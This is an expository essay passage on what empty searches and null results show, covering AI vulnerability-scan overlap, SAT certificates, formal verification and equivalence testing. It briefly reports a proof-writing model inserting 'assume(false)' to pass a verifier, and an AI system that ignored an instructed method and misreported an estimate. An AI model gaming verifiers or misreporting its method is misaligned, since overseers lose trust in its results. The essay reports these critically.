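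Another option is to test the searcher on an old version of the code that contains real flaws people have since found and fixed. *DeepsecBench*, from the software company Vercel, does this by measuring how many of 231 known findings in one codebase an AI model can find. The best run found 30.7%, and 20 of the 25 runs found less than 20%. Vercel keeps the codebase secret because a model that had memorised the fixes would score close to 100%. These flaws are realistic, but somebody has already found them, so sensitivity to undiscovered flaws is probably lower.

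### Overlap between searches

When nobody has planted anything, two or more independent searches can be used instead of controls. A biologist who wants to know how many fish live in a lake can catch 100, mark them and put them back. If 20 of the next 100 fish caught have marks, the marked fish seem to be about 20% of the population, so the lake has about 500 fish. This method is called *capture–recapture*. In software review, the flaws one reviewer finds correspond to the marked fish, and their share of the flaws a second reviewer finds estimates their share of all flaws.

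In November 2026, the security company Echo published suitable data from three AI models in a press release, reproduced in IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026). Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search three widely used open-source projects for vulnerabilities, with the same instructions and validation process. The models initially produced 446 findings. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, explains that Echo then removed duplicates, false alarms, documented behaviour and problems that no attacker could reach. Of the 121 potential issues left, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

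How many did all three miss? The statistician Anne Chao's estimator answers this from the number of issues found once and the number found twice. It is easiest to derive if each model has the same probability p of finding each of N issues, independently of the others. Then the expected numbers are:

- found by no model: N(1 − p)^3
- found by exactly one: 3Np(1 − p)^2
- found by exactly two: 3Np^2(1 − p)

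Squaring the second quantity and dividing by the third gives 3N(1 − p)^3, which is three times the first. So the number missed by all three is about f₁²/(3f₂), where f₁ is the number found by exactly one model and f₂ the number found by exactly two. Chao's estimator for three searches is usually written in an equivalent form:

(2/3) × f₁² / (2f₂) = (2/3) × 100² / (2 × 20) ≈ 167

By this estimate, the code contained about 288 issues. Each model alone found about one in six of them, and the three together found 42%, which leaves about 167 missed. The estimate of missed issues is sensitive to small changes in the overlap between models. It would be 120 if 25 issues had been found by exactly two models and 95 by only one, and 245 if those counts had been 15 and 105.

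#### Which way is the estimate wrong?

The estimate is too low because some issues are harder to find than others. Several models find the easy issues, so the overlap is large and the search looks more complete than it is. Suppose the code also contained 500 very obscure flaws, each with a 1% chance of being found by each model. On average, the models would find about 15 of these, nearly all by only one model each. Chao's estimate would rise from 167 to about 218, but the true number of missed issues would be about 650.

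Shared blind spots have the same effect. If no model can recognise a certain kind of flaw, the overlap between their findings gives no evidence that such flaws exist. Statisticians therefore usually treat Chao's figure as a lower bound.

The estimate may also be too high because models specialise. If they consistently look in different places, their findings overlap less than those of independent searchers would. In *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026), Echo researcher Yuval Saggie describes a flaw that lets a 512-byte input crash a service. Only Mythos found it. GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol read that code while looking for a different kind of attack.

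The other is false alarms, since the validation process did not establish that all 121 issues were real. The models rated 55 of them High or Critical, and Echo tried to exploit each of those. According to Smith, 31 kept their rating, 11 worked but did less damage, and 13 did not work. False alarms are more likely than real flaws to come from a single model. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a benchmark from the security company Snyk, 134 of the 158 known flaws that models found turned up in all five repeated runs, while half of the 161 additional reports appeared in only one run. Not all of those were necessarily false, but such reports increase the number of issues found once, which the formula squares. If 13 in 55 of Echo's 121 issues were false and each came from a single model, about 71 real issues found by only one model would remain, and the estimate would fall to about 84.

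Pooling the three projects can bias the estimate in either direction. IT Business Net reports that Mythos had the most validated findings overall but that GPT-5.6 Sol led on one project. Pooling makes the estimate too high if each model does well on a different project, and too low if all of them do well on the same project and badly on another. Estimating each project separately would avoid this error.

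Each model also searched each project only once, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs. In the Pillow scans, a second run of the same model repeated about three-quarters of the first run's findings. In Echo's test, any two models shared only about 16% of an average model's findings. The lower overlap between models suggests that they do differ, although the Pillow runs all started from the same list of candidates, which must have increased their overlap.

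Echo sells a product that runs several models on the same code, so it has a commercial interest in low overlap. Other vendors report similar figures. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) covers one such study, from Contrast Security.

These problems make the estimate of 167 unreliable. The results better support a weaker conclusion, that a clean report from a single run of one of these models would be weak evidence that such code had no flaws. Even if the three models together missed nothing, the average model found 48 of the 121 issues, or 39%, and any issue that all three missed would lower that share.

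A capture–recapture estimate is useful only if someone calculates it from the overlap between sources. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an AI system that was instructed to use this method to estimate how many different documents three online sources held. The system named the method in its answer but scaled up from a small sample instead, although it had already downloaded the data needed to compare the sources. Its estimate was about a tenth of the true number, 1,505. A reader can guard against this by asking for the counts behind the estimate, such as the 100, 20 and 1 in Echo's case.

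### Attackers choose their inputs

All four methods describe the search that produced the data, and attackers search differently. Suppose a program crashes whenever four particular bytes of its input have one exact value. About one random input in 4.3 billion has that value, so a fuzzer that ran a billion random inputs would have a 79% chance of causing no crash. If none occurred, the rule of three would put the failure rate below three in a billion, which is correct for random inputs. But an attacker who reads the source code can see which value causes the crash and send it on the first attempt.

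The same formula can give a bound for a different group if that group does the sampling. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas apply Good–Turing to reports from people trying out a program before its release, so their result is about ordinary users. A bug behind an obscure menu has little effect on that result because few users go there, but an attacker may go there for that very reason.

Error seeding and capture–recapture also have this problem, even though they estimate a number of flaws, because their estimates come from the flaws that particular reviewers could find. An attacker with another model or technique may easily find a flaw that those reviewers almost never would, and the attacker needs only one. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI vulnerability research, reports that AI agents have found vulnerabilities in code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years. The residual risk under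 fuzzing could have been very low in that code even though it still contained those vulnerabilities.

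## When can an absence be proved outright?

Unlike the four estimates above, a proof that no input triggers a flaw holds for every attacker if its assumptions are true. Researchers prove absences in three main ways. They check every case and keep a record that others can check, they prove that a program meets a precise description, or they show that the thing's existence would contradict general principles.

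### The projective plane of order 10

A projective plane is a set of points and lines in which any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet in exactly one point. A plane has order n if every line contains n + 1 points. Such a plane has n² + n + 1 points and the same number of lines. The Fano plane, which has order 2, has seven points and seven lines, with three points on each line. A plane of order 10 would have 111 points and 111 lines, with 11 points on each line.

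Mathematicians have constructed planes of every order that is a prime or a power of a prime, including 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. A theorem that Bruck and Ryser published in 1949 rules out order 6, because 6 is not the sum of two squares. Bright (2026) points out in *Can We Trust the Machine?* that the theorem does not rule out order 10, because 10 = 1² + 3².

Someone who had a plane of order 10 could write it as a table with a row for each line and a column for each point, putting a 1 where the point lies on the line and a 0 elsewhere. Every row and column would contain eleven 1s, and no four 1s would form the corners of a rectangle, because two lines share only one point. Such a table would be a witness, and a computer could check it in well under a second. But there are about 10^3709 ways to fill a table of this size with 0s and 1s, so nobody can try them all to show that no witness exists.

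Mathematicians reduced the work with coding theory. Adding some of the table's rows together, with 1 + 1 counted as 0, gives a new row of 0s and 1s. Let w12 be the number of different rows with exactly twelve 1s that can arise in this way, and define w15, w16 and w19 similarly. Every plane of order 10 would have to satisfy this equation:

w19 = 141 × w12 − 27 × w15 + 7 × w16 + 24,675

Computer searches in the 1970s and 1980s showed that w12, w15 and w16 would all be zero, so a plane would have to produce 24,675 rows with nineteen 1s. The last search was for a plane that produced at least one such row. If no such plane existed, the equation could not hold, so no plane could exist at all.

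*The nonexistence of finite projective planes of order 10* (Lam, Thiel and Swiercz, 1989) reported this last search, which took about two years on a VAX minicomputer and three months on a Cray-1A supercomputer. The programs started from more than half a million partly filled tables and could not complete any of them.

#### Why nobody could check it

Walsh's *prob025*, an entry in a collection of test problems, lists a New York Times headline from December 1988, "Is a Math Proof a Proof If No One Can Check It?" Clement Lam expressed similar doubts in *Is This Really the End?*, calling the outcome "only an experimental result" and asking for independent verification. No human could follow all the calculations, and Lam knew from experience how easy it was to make programming mistakes. After the Cray had finished the search, the team learned that the program had failed on one of the starting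 tables, and they found another after newspapers had reported the result. They settled both by the end of January 1989.

The Cray also reportedly had a random memory error about once every thousand hours, so Lam expected two or three during the run, and any of them could have silently deleted a branch of the search. Lam still trusted the result because, if a plane existed, each of the 24,675 rows would have led to a starting table from which the search could find it, and a few random faults were very unlikely to spoil all of them.

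This is a good argument that random faults did not reduce the search's sensitivity much. It is a weaker argument against a programming mistake, which could have removed every route to the plane in the same way.

#### The search with certificates

In 2011, a master's student named Roy repeated the search with new code and also found no plane. Bright, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem*, instead translated the problem into logical formulas, with a true-or-false variable for each cell of the table. They gave the formulas to SAT solvers, general-purpose programs that look for values of the variables that make a formula true. If a solver finds none, it can write a *certificate*, a record of a proof or exhaustive search that a simple independent program can check.

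The certificates for the last search filled about 120 terabytes. Checking them took about 33,000 hours of processor time, roughly twice as long as producing them. A companion paper, *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Weight 16 Codewords in Lam's Problem* (2020), had already supplied about a terabyte of certificates for the claim that w16 is zero.

The new search confirmed that no plane of order 10 exists, but also exposed discrepancies in both earlier searches. The starting tables fall into 45 cases, and in eight of these the new count differed from the one Lam's team had published. The totals differ by only 549 out of about 639,000, but in one case Lam's team reported 5,958 tables and the certificates show 8,040. If the program searched only the published number, it missed about 2,000 tables. Bright and colleagues could not find the cause, because the old code and data no longer exist. Roy's total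 matched neither of the others. Bright also reports that the SAT solver found a partial plane with 51 columns that Roy's search had supposedly ruled out.

Two searches with apparent errors had therefore reached the right answer. Lam's argument about many routes to the plane may explain why, but nobody could have known the answer was right from the searches' agreement alone.

The certificates show that the formulas have no solution, but a person has to trust several older mathematical results, including one from a 1974 doctoral thesis, and the scripts that wrote the formulas. In August 2026, Bright still listed the translation into formulas as something to trust, and hoped that someone would verify it in a program such as Lean.

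### How a program checks that no solution exists

A certificate breaks the proof into steps that need no insight to check. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example with two variables and four conditions:

1. x or y
2. x or not-y
3. not-x or y
4. not-x or not-y

No setting of x and y satisfies all four, and the certificate proves this in two steps.

The first step adds a fifth condition, "x", with the hint "1, 2". To check it, the program assumes x is false. Condition 1 then forces y to be true, which makes condition 2 false. So x can't be false, and the program accepts the new condition.

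The second step adds an empty condition, which nothing can satisfy, with the hint "5, 3, 4". Condition 5 makes x true, condition 3 then makes y true, and these values make condition 4 false. The program has reached a contradiction without assuming anything new, so the original four conditions have no solution.

Real certificates can contain billions of such steps, but the checker only follows the hints. The solver does the hard part, which is finding the right steps. It can use any method, and can even have bugs, because the checker rejects any certificate that contains a wrong step. Because the checker does so little, it can be small enough for people to prove it correct. Some formulas may have no short certificates, since nobody has settled whether NP equals coNP.

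### Proving that software is correct

A proof can cover every input of a program at once. Formal verification starts with a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do, and a model, a mathematical description of the program and the machine that runs it. The proof shows that every behavior the model allows meets the specification, and a computer checks each step.

Suppose a program copies n bytes into a space with room for n bytes, and the specification is that it never writes outside that space. In the model, a counter i starts at 0, the program writes to position i only while i is less than n, and i goes up by one after each write. Since i is never negative, every write lands between positions 0 and n − 1. This argument holds for every length n and for any content of the bytes.

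The argument assumes, though, that i can grow without limit. If the real program stores i in 32 bits and n can exceed the largest value that fits, i can wrap around to a negative number and the program can write outside the space. The proof would still be valid, but only for a model that doesn't match how the machine stores i.

#### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that controls memory and access to the hardware. Its developers proved that its code does what a detailed specification requires. According to the seL4 project, this also rules out whole classes of common errors, including buffer overflows, memory leaks and attempts to use an empty pointer.

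The project publishes the conditions under which this holds. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these:

- The parts written in assembly language, which handle entry to the kernel and direct access to hardware, are correct. An older version of the list from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, put these at about 600 lines.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
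- The code that manages the processor's caches and address tables is correct and does not affect the kernel's behaviour in other ways.
- The code that starts the kernel is correct.

The seL4 project made these assumptions to keep the work within a research project's resources, and says all of them could in principle be removed. It also warns that users may have expectations of the kernel that the proved properties do not cover.

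A list like this makes the result much more useful than an unqualified verdict. Someone who relies on seL4 can see from it that the start-up code needs a separate review, whereas the May scan of curl listed areas as "clean" without stating such limits.

#### The Miden audit

The security firm Trail of Bits used proofs in an audit of the Miden virtual machine. Miden runs programs and produces cryptographic evidence that it ran them correctly, so other people can trust the result without seeing the programs' private data. Its core library is written in a new assembly language whose instructions take their inputs from a stack without naming them. A reader therefore can't tell from a single line which values that line uses.

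The firm had six months to prepare, and its staff had AI agents build the tools the language lacked (Dahlgren, 2026, *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*). These included a decompiler that translates the assembly code into a more readable form, a program that analyses the code for problems, and a model of the machine in Lean.

The tools found real security flaws. In one, the code accepted a value from the prover, the party who claims to have run the program, without checking it. A dishonest prover could have chosen this value to forge digital signatures and steal money from account holders. The Lean work also produced 95 machine-checked proofs of correctness covering a large component of the core library.

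These proofs would have been useful even if the audit had found no flaws. When an ordinary review finds nothing, the client doesn't know how likely the review was to catch a flaw, but each proof establishes its statement for every input, and anyone with Lean can recheck it. However, the proofs depend on the Lean model behaving like the real machine, and that model was new too. They also don't cover procedures without proofs.

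#### Proofs on a larger scale

Formal verification used to take experts years, so it was practical for few projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

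Proofs about compiled code also need fewer assumptions than proofs about source code, which may not hold for the running program if the compiler translates the source wrongly. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a machine-checked proof that does not depend on the compiler and covers everything a Linux process does while running one complete program, including the standard library code inside it.

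If the checker is sound, nobody has to read 180 million lines of proof, but people still need to read the statements that the proofs establish. For example, a library proved never to write outside its memory may still return wrong answers.

### An impossibility theorem that assumed too much

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. Some physicists suspected that each particle also had unknown properties, called hidden variables, that fixed every result in advance. In 1932, the mathematician John von Neumann published an argument that no theory with hidden variables could agree with quantum mechanics.

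Von Neumann's argument relied on a rule about averages. In quantum mechanics, the average of a sum of two quantities equals the sum of their averages, even if no experiment can measure the two together. He required the same of every group of particles whose hidden variables were identical.

In suitable units, measuring an electron's spin along any direction gives +1 or −1. No experiment can measure the spin along two perpendicular directions at once, but the mathematics still defines the sum of the two spins. This sum is √2 times the spin along the direction halfway between the two directions, so measuring it gives +√2 or −√2.

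Electrons with the same hidden variables all give the same results, so each average is the value itself. Von Neumann's rule then requires the values to add up. But adding two values that are each +1 or −1 gives −2, 0 or 2, never √2 or −√2. So no hidden variables can obey the rule, and this derivation is valid.

The rule was too strong because experiments measure mixtures of electrons with different hidden variables, and only the averages over the mixture have to add up. Suppose physicists prepare electrons whose spin points at right angles to all three of these directions. Quantum mechanics predicts an average of zero for each direction. If the hidden variables fixed the three results as if by separate coin tosses, the values would not add up for any single electron, but the averages would all be zero, as predicted, and so would still add up.

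The German philosopher Grete Hermann published this objection in 1935. She wrote that the proof "stands or falls with this assumption" and that von Neumann had justified it only for ordinary quantum states. According to *John Bell and the Nature of the Quantum World* (2014), physicists ignored her and accepted von Neumann's proof because of his reputation. In 1952, David Bohm published a counterexample to the broad claim, a hidden-variable theory that reproduces the predictions of quantum mechanics. The physicist John Bell made the same objection as Hermann in 1966, without knowing of her work, and added a simple example of his own.

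In *Homer nodded*, Mermin and Schack (2018) trace the mistake through von Neumann's four assumptions. Two describe averages and measurements, and two connect physical quantities with the mathematical objects that represent them. Von Neumann noticed that hidden variables would violate at least one of the four. He thought the two about mathematical objects would fail, and concluded that quantum mechanics itself would have to be false if hidden variables existed. He overlooked the possibility of giving up the rule about averages, which would do no harm because ordinary quantum mechanics needs that rule only for mixtures.

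Jeffrey Bub and Dennis Dieks (*Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, 2018) dispute that von Neumann made a mistake. They read the rule as a definition of the sum of two quantities that cannot be measured together, and a definition cannot be false. Mermin and Schack reply that another of the four assumptions already supplies a definition, so the rule is a real restriction. Their reply seems right to the extent that the sum of two spins has a meaning without the rule, as the √2 example shows. The dispute continues, and *Hidden Variables* (2024) attempts to rehabilitate von Neumann's analysis. Whatever von Neumann meant, Bohm's theory shows that the theorem excludes fewer theories than physicists believed for decades.

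Bell also proved a better theorem, which required averages to add up only for quantities that an experiment can measure together and still excluded hidden variables for all but the simplest quantum systems. He then questioned this theorem because it assumed that the result of measuring one quantity does not depend on what else the experiment measures with it. A hidden-variable theory can escape the theorem by dropping that assumption.

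### Where verified systems still fail

Von Neumann reasoned correctly from a flawed premise. Verified software tends to fail in a similar way. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs that keep copies of the same data on several computers. The researchers read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

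| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | It did not guarantee that a repeated request takes effect only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | With incompatible libraries, a tool accepted incorrect programs |
| Code between the verified part and the network or disk | 11 | A specially written request let a client inject commands |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The zero in the last row is itself a negative result, but the search behind it was probably fairly sensitive. Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for protocol bugs and spent more than eight months on the study. They found bugs elsewhere in the same systems, and they report that even mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs. So the proofs seem to have removed the kind of bug they covered. The study is nearly ten years old and covers only three research prototypes, but newer cases are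 similar.

In 2026, an AI-assisted test of a compression library written and verified in Lean ran the code 105 million times. The account quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports no memory errors in the library's own code. The test did find two bugs, both in code the proofs did not cover. One was in the runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. The other was in the part of the library that reads ZIP files. kirancodes.me explains that a 156-byte file could specify a size of several exabytes, and the program would crash trying to reserve that much memory. The developers had proved that compression and decompression worked, but nothing about the file reader.

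#### Wrong specifications

Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) describes an error in the specification of libcrux, a verified cryptographic library. One formula, which should turn a compressed zero back into zero, gave a nonzero number. For five of the settings, its results differed from the official US standard on every input. The code was correct, so it didn't match the specification. No sound proof could have shown that the two matched, so the library's "verified" label can't have covered the link between them.

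A specification can also be correct but incomplete. Suppose it requires a sorting program to return a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The specification also has to require the output to contain the same items as the input.

#### Faulty checkers

The checker can also introduce errors. Philipp tested several proof checkers in 2026 and found three that accepted false proofs. One of them, drat-trim, read the number 010 as 8 because some programming languages use a leading zero to mark base-eight numbers. It therefore reported a false contradiction between a condition on variable 8 and one on variable 10. A tool distributed with drat-trim accepted a final step with no hints.

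Bright and colleagues used drat-trim to check about 4 gigabytes of their certificates. The base-eight bug probably did not affect these, because it requires numbers written in this unusual way. Rechecking them with another program would remove the doubt.

Comparing independent checkers can reveal such bugs. The project behind Lean (2026) hosts several versions of its kernel, the small part that checks proofs, written by different developers in different programming languages. If they disagree about a proof, at least one has an error.

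A correct checker can still accept a proof about the wrong formula. Philipp describes Sundance, a solver that ignored commands to discard certain conditions. It found a contradiction among conditions that should no longer have applied and wrote a valid certificate for it. Philipp's verified checker accepted the certificate because the formula in it had no solution, but the user had asked about a different formula.

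AI-written proofs add a further risk, since training can reward a model for getting a program past the verifier by any means. Philipp cites a model that learned to insert "assume(false)", which makes the verifier treat a falsehood as true, so that any claim can then be proved. People or separate tools therefore have to check for such shortcuts, even if they don't read the rest of the proof.

#### Reading the statement

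With a checked proof, people no longer have to ask whether an empty search missed a flaw, but they do have to ask whether the proved statement is the right one and whether its assumptions hold. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that AI has moved the bottleneck in verification from writing proofs to choosing specifications and models.

The second question usually involves far less reading. Fonseca and colleagues studied systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines, and all the bugs they found were in parts that typically came to a few hundred lines. But a short statement can be hard to judge. Von Neumann's rule about averages fits on one line, and most physicists accepted it for more than thirty years.

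## How should a study that finds no effect be read?

A *null result* is a study outcome that does not show the effect looked for. When a drug trial gives a null result, the drug may have no effect, or one too small to matter, or the trial may have been too small to detect a useful effect. Researchers cannot prove that a drug does nothing in the way they can prove a claim about every input of a program, because the difference they measure between patients who were given the drug and patients who were not is partly chance.

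Three statistical terms help tell these cases apart. A result is *statistically significant*, by the usual standard, if data at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. The *power* of a study is the probability that it gives a significant result if there is an effect of a stated size. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range of effect sizes that fit the data, calculated by a method that captures the true effect in 95% of repeated studies.

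A study's power is its sensitivity, so the rule for updating on an empty search also applies to null results, with one correction for false positives. Even when there is no effect, 5% of studies give a significant result by chance, so only 95% give a null result. If the effect is real and the study has 80% power, a null result occurs 20% of the time. A null result is therefore 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, times as likely if there is no effect as if there is one. At 20% power the ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, so a null result is very weak evidence that there is no effect.

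### "Negative" trials

Doctors often call a trial without a significant difference "negative". Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, object that the word suggests the trial has shown there is no difference. One of their examples compared the drug octreotide with injections into the vein for patients with internal bleeding. The researchers reported needing 1,800 patients, but only 100 took part. The trial had a 5% chance of a significant result if the treatments differed by the amount the researchers considered worthwhile. This is no higher than the false-alarm rate, so the null result was no evidence against such a difference. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

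Many trials that reported no effect could have missed a large benefit. Freiman, Chalmers and colleagues (1978) re-examined 71 "negative" trials in *The importance of beta, the type II error and sample size*. They calculated each trial's chance of missing a large benefit, then checked whether its 90% confidence interval was still compatible with one.

| True improvement | Trials with more than a 10% chance of missing it | Trials whose interval still allowed it |
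|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67 of 71 | 57 of 71 |
| 50% | 50 of 71 | 34 of 71 |

The second column of numbers is more useful once a trial has finished. Only four trials had a 90% chance of detecting a 25% improvement, but the results of 14 ruled it out. This can happen when patients on the new treatment do worse than the control group, which moves the whole confidence interval away from a benefit. Freiman and colleagues concluded that many of the 71 treatments had never had a fair test, but they did not show that any of them worked.

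Their paper became famous but did not change practice much. *Statistical Power, Sample Size, and Their Reporting in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Moher, Dulberg and Wells, 1994) examined trials published in three leading medical journals between 1975 and 1990. Of 70 trials with null results, 16% had at least 80% power to detect a 25% difference, and 36% had that much power to detect a 50% difference. Power did not improve steadily over time. *The Impact of Study Size on Meta-analyses* (2013) covered 14,886 analyses from the Cochrane database, a large collection of medical reviews. In 70% of them, none of the included studies had enough power to detect a 30% reduction in risk.

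Misreading a study that finds no effect can delay a treatment that works. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of drugs, mostly streptokinase, that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five gave a significant result, but pooling all 24 showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Because most of the trials had null results, doctors took years to recognise the benefit.

Researchers still often mistake a nonsignificant result for evidence of no effect. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles from 2009, 2015 and 2021 that discussed a nonsignificant finding. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treated the finding as showing no effect, and that only 4% to 8% openly considered that the study might have missed one. The first figure is high partly because they counted mild wording such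 as "the groups were similar". They found no significant change across the three years, but this does not show that the rate stayed the same.

An ordinary significance test is still reasonable for some decisions. Altman and Bland accept that doctors should usually not adopt a new treatment without positive evidence for it, so a null result is enough reason to keep waiting, even if nobody knows whether the treatment works. They are less comfortable applying the same rule to a suspected danger, such as pesticide residues in drinking water, where waiting could do harm.

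### Testing for equivalence

Suppose researchers compare a cheap blood-pressure drug with an expensive one. Before the trial, doctors agree that a difference of less than 2 units in either direction would not matter to patients. This 2-unit limit is called the *equivalence margin*.

An ordinary test assumes there is no difference and checks whether the data contradict this. An equivalence test assumes instead that the difference is at least 2 units in either direction. It passes only if the data contradict this in both directions, which means the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely between −2 and 2. The interval is 90% because the method consists of two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.

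The trial finds a difference of 0.5 units. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically lands from the truth by chance. If the standard error is 1, the interval is 0.5 ± 1.645, or about −1.1 to 2.1, and the test fails because the upper end is beyond the margin. If the standard error is 0.5, the interval is about −0.3 to 1.3, and the test passes. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many patients.

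| Standard error | p-value of the ordinary test | Significant difference? | 90% interval | Equivalent within ±2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | no | −1.1 to 2.1 | no |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | no | −0.3 to 1.3 | yes |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | yes | 0.2 to 0.8 | yes |

The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the drugs are equally good. The trial with the highest p-value is the least informative and is inconclusive, though many readers would take it as the best evidence that the drugs are equally good. The last trial found a real difference that is too small to matter.

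Equivalence tests can also lack power. Two identical drugs would pass only about 28% of the time with a standard error of 1, but about 98% of the time with a standard error of 0.5. A failed equivalence test therefore does not show that a difference exists.

The best argument for the equivalence test is that it controls the error people care about. If the true difference is 2 or more, the test passes at most 5% of the time, and this requires no assumptions about which effects were likely beforehand. Different drugs also rarely have exactly the same effect, so a large enough study would nearly always find some difference. Usually, then, the only absence worth testing for is that of a difference too large to ignore, which is what the equivalence test does.

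However, the guarantee covers only chance. If most patients in both groups stopped taking their pills, the measured difference would be close to zero and the trial could easily pass. Researchers can guard against this with a positive control. For example, they could add a placebo group and check that the trial detects the known benefit of the expensive drug.

Claims of no effect often fail equivalence tests, even with generous margins. Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, reproduced the estimates behind 135 such claims from leading economics journals. Depending on the version of the test, 36% to 63% of the estimates failed, even though the margins were larger than many published effects in economics. Researchers he surveyed considered about 11% to 13% acceptable. Lowering the failure rate to that level would require treating nearly 75% of published effects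 in economics as practically zero. Fitzgerald concludes that claims of no effect in these journals have unacceptably high error rates, although a failed test does not show that any particular claim is false.

### Choosing the margin

A researcher who picks the margin after seeing the data can make any study pass an equivalence test by setting the margin just outside the interval. In the trial with a standard error of 1, changing the margin from 2 to 2.2 is enough. Campbell and Gustafson (2018) show in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* that if the researcher always does this, the test does not control the error rate.

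A margin fixed in advance can still be a bad one. The maker of ximelagatran, a blood thinner, wanted to show that the drug prevented strokes about as well as the standard drug, warfarin. It needed only one side of the equivalence test, because a better drug would also be acceptable. The margin was 2 percentage points a year. In *SPORTIF V*, a trial with 3,922 patients, 1.6% of patients a year had a stroke or similar event on ximelagatran and 1.2% on warfarin. *Ximelagatran vs warfarin for stroke prevention in patients with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation* (2005) reports a 95% interval for the difference of −0.13 to 1.03 points. The whole interval was below the margin, so the drug passed.

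Because 1.2% of warfarin patients had an event, a drug could pass with a margin of 2 points even if its rate were almost 3.2%, more than two and a half times as high. Public Citizen's *Testimony on Ximelagatran (Exanta)* says that the company had assumed a warfarin rate of 3.1%, which makes the same margin look less extreme. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, opposed approval, but it quotes reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who also thought the margin too generous. Judged by the 95% interval, the drug would have failed with a margin of 1 point. The FDA refused approval, partly because of signs of liver damage. A second trial had favoured ximelagatran, but doctors and patients in that trial knew who was taking which drug.

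Choosing a margin late can be legitimate. Campbell and Gustafson describe a trial of inhaled insulin whose sponsor had set no margin. The FDA's statistician applied the standard margin for insulins, 0.4 points on a measure of blood sugar, and the upper end of the interval was 0.3, below that margin. This was safe because the standard did not depend on the trial's data. For fields without a standard, Fitzgerald proposes asking independent experts or affected people what the smallest meaningful effect would be.

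In *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, Koobs and Koning (2026) argue that researchers can rarely justify a single margin, and should report the smallest margin the data support instead of a pass-or-fail verdict. For the first two blood-pressure trials, those margins would be about 2.1 and 1.3 units. A doctor who cares about differences above 1.5 units could then use the second trial and ignore the first.

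Campbell and Gustafson call a margin chosen like this "pathological", because every study supports some margin. Their objection applies if a researcher then declares the drugs equivalent, but not if the researcher presents the margin only as a limit on the effect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), an AI paper, keeps to this distinction by calling its margins "exclusion bounds" and treating a result with a bound of ±0.427 as inconclusive.

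### Bayes factors

Unlike the equivalence test, a *Bayes factor* uses the expected size of the effect. It compares how probable the data are if there is no effect with how probable they are if there is an effect of the expected size.

In the trial with an estimate of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.5, the data are about 55 times as probable under no difference as under a difference of exactly 2. They are equally probable under no difference and under a difference of exactly 1, because the estimate lies halfway between the two.

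Researchers rarely expect one exact value, so a Bayes factor usually averages over a range of effects. A simple choice is a normal curve centred on zero with standard deviation τ, which puts about two-thirds of the expected effects between −τ and τ. If s is the standard error and z is the estimate divided by s, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect is

√(1 + τ²/s²) × exp(−z²τ² / (2(s² + τ²)))

| Expected effects (τ) | Bayes factor, standard error 1 | Bayes factor, standard error 0.5 |
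|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 12 |

*Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) gives a common convention in which a Bayes factor of 3 is moderate evidence for no effect and 10 is strong evidence. The more precise trial goes from inconclusive to strong evidence for no difference when only the size of the expected difference changes. Even the less precise trial, which could not exclude a difference of 2, gives almost strong evidence for no difference if the researchers had expected differences of around 10.

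The calculation is correct, since both trials are strong evidence against differences that large. But a researcher who wants to report "no effect" can exaggerate the expected effect, just as one might widen a margin. Readers can guard against this by asking where the expectation came from and what the factor would be for smaller effects.

A Bayes factor separates an uninformative study from evidence of absence, whereas a nonsignificant p-value can occur in either case. A factor near 1 means the data hardly distinguish the hypotheses. Readers can also multiply their prior odds of no effect by the Bayes factor, much as they would update the odds after a search that finds nothing.

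*Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* calculated Bayes factors for 43 null results from the 2015 volume of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The evidence for no effect was strong on average but varied greatly, and larger studies generally gave stronger evidence.

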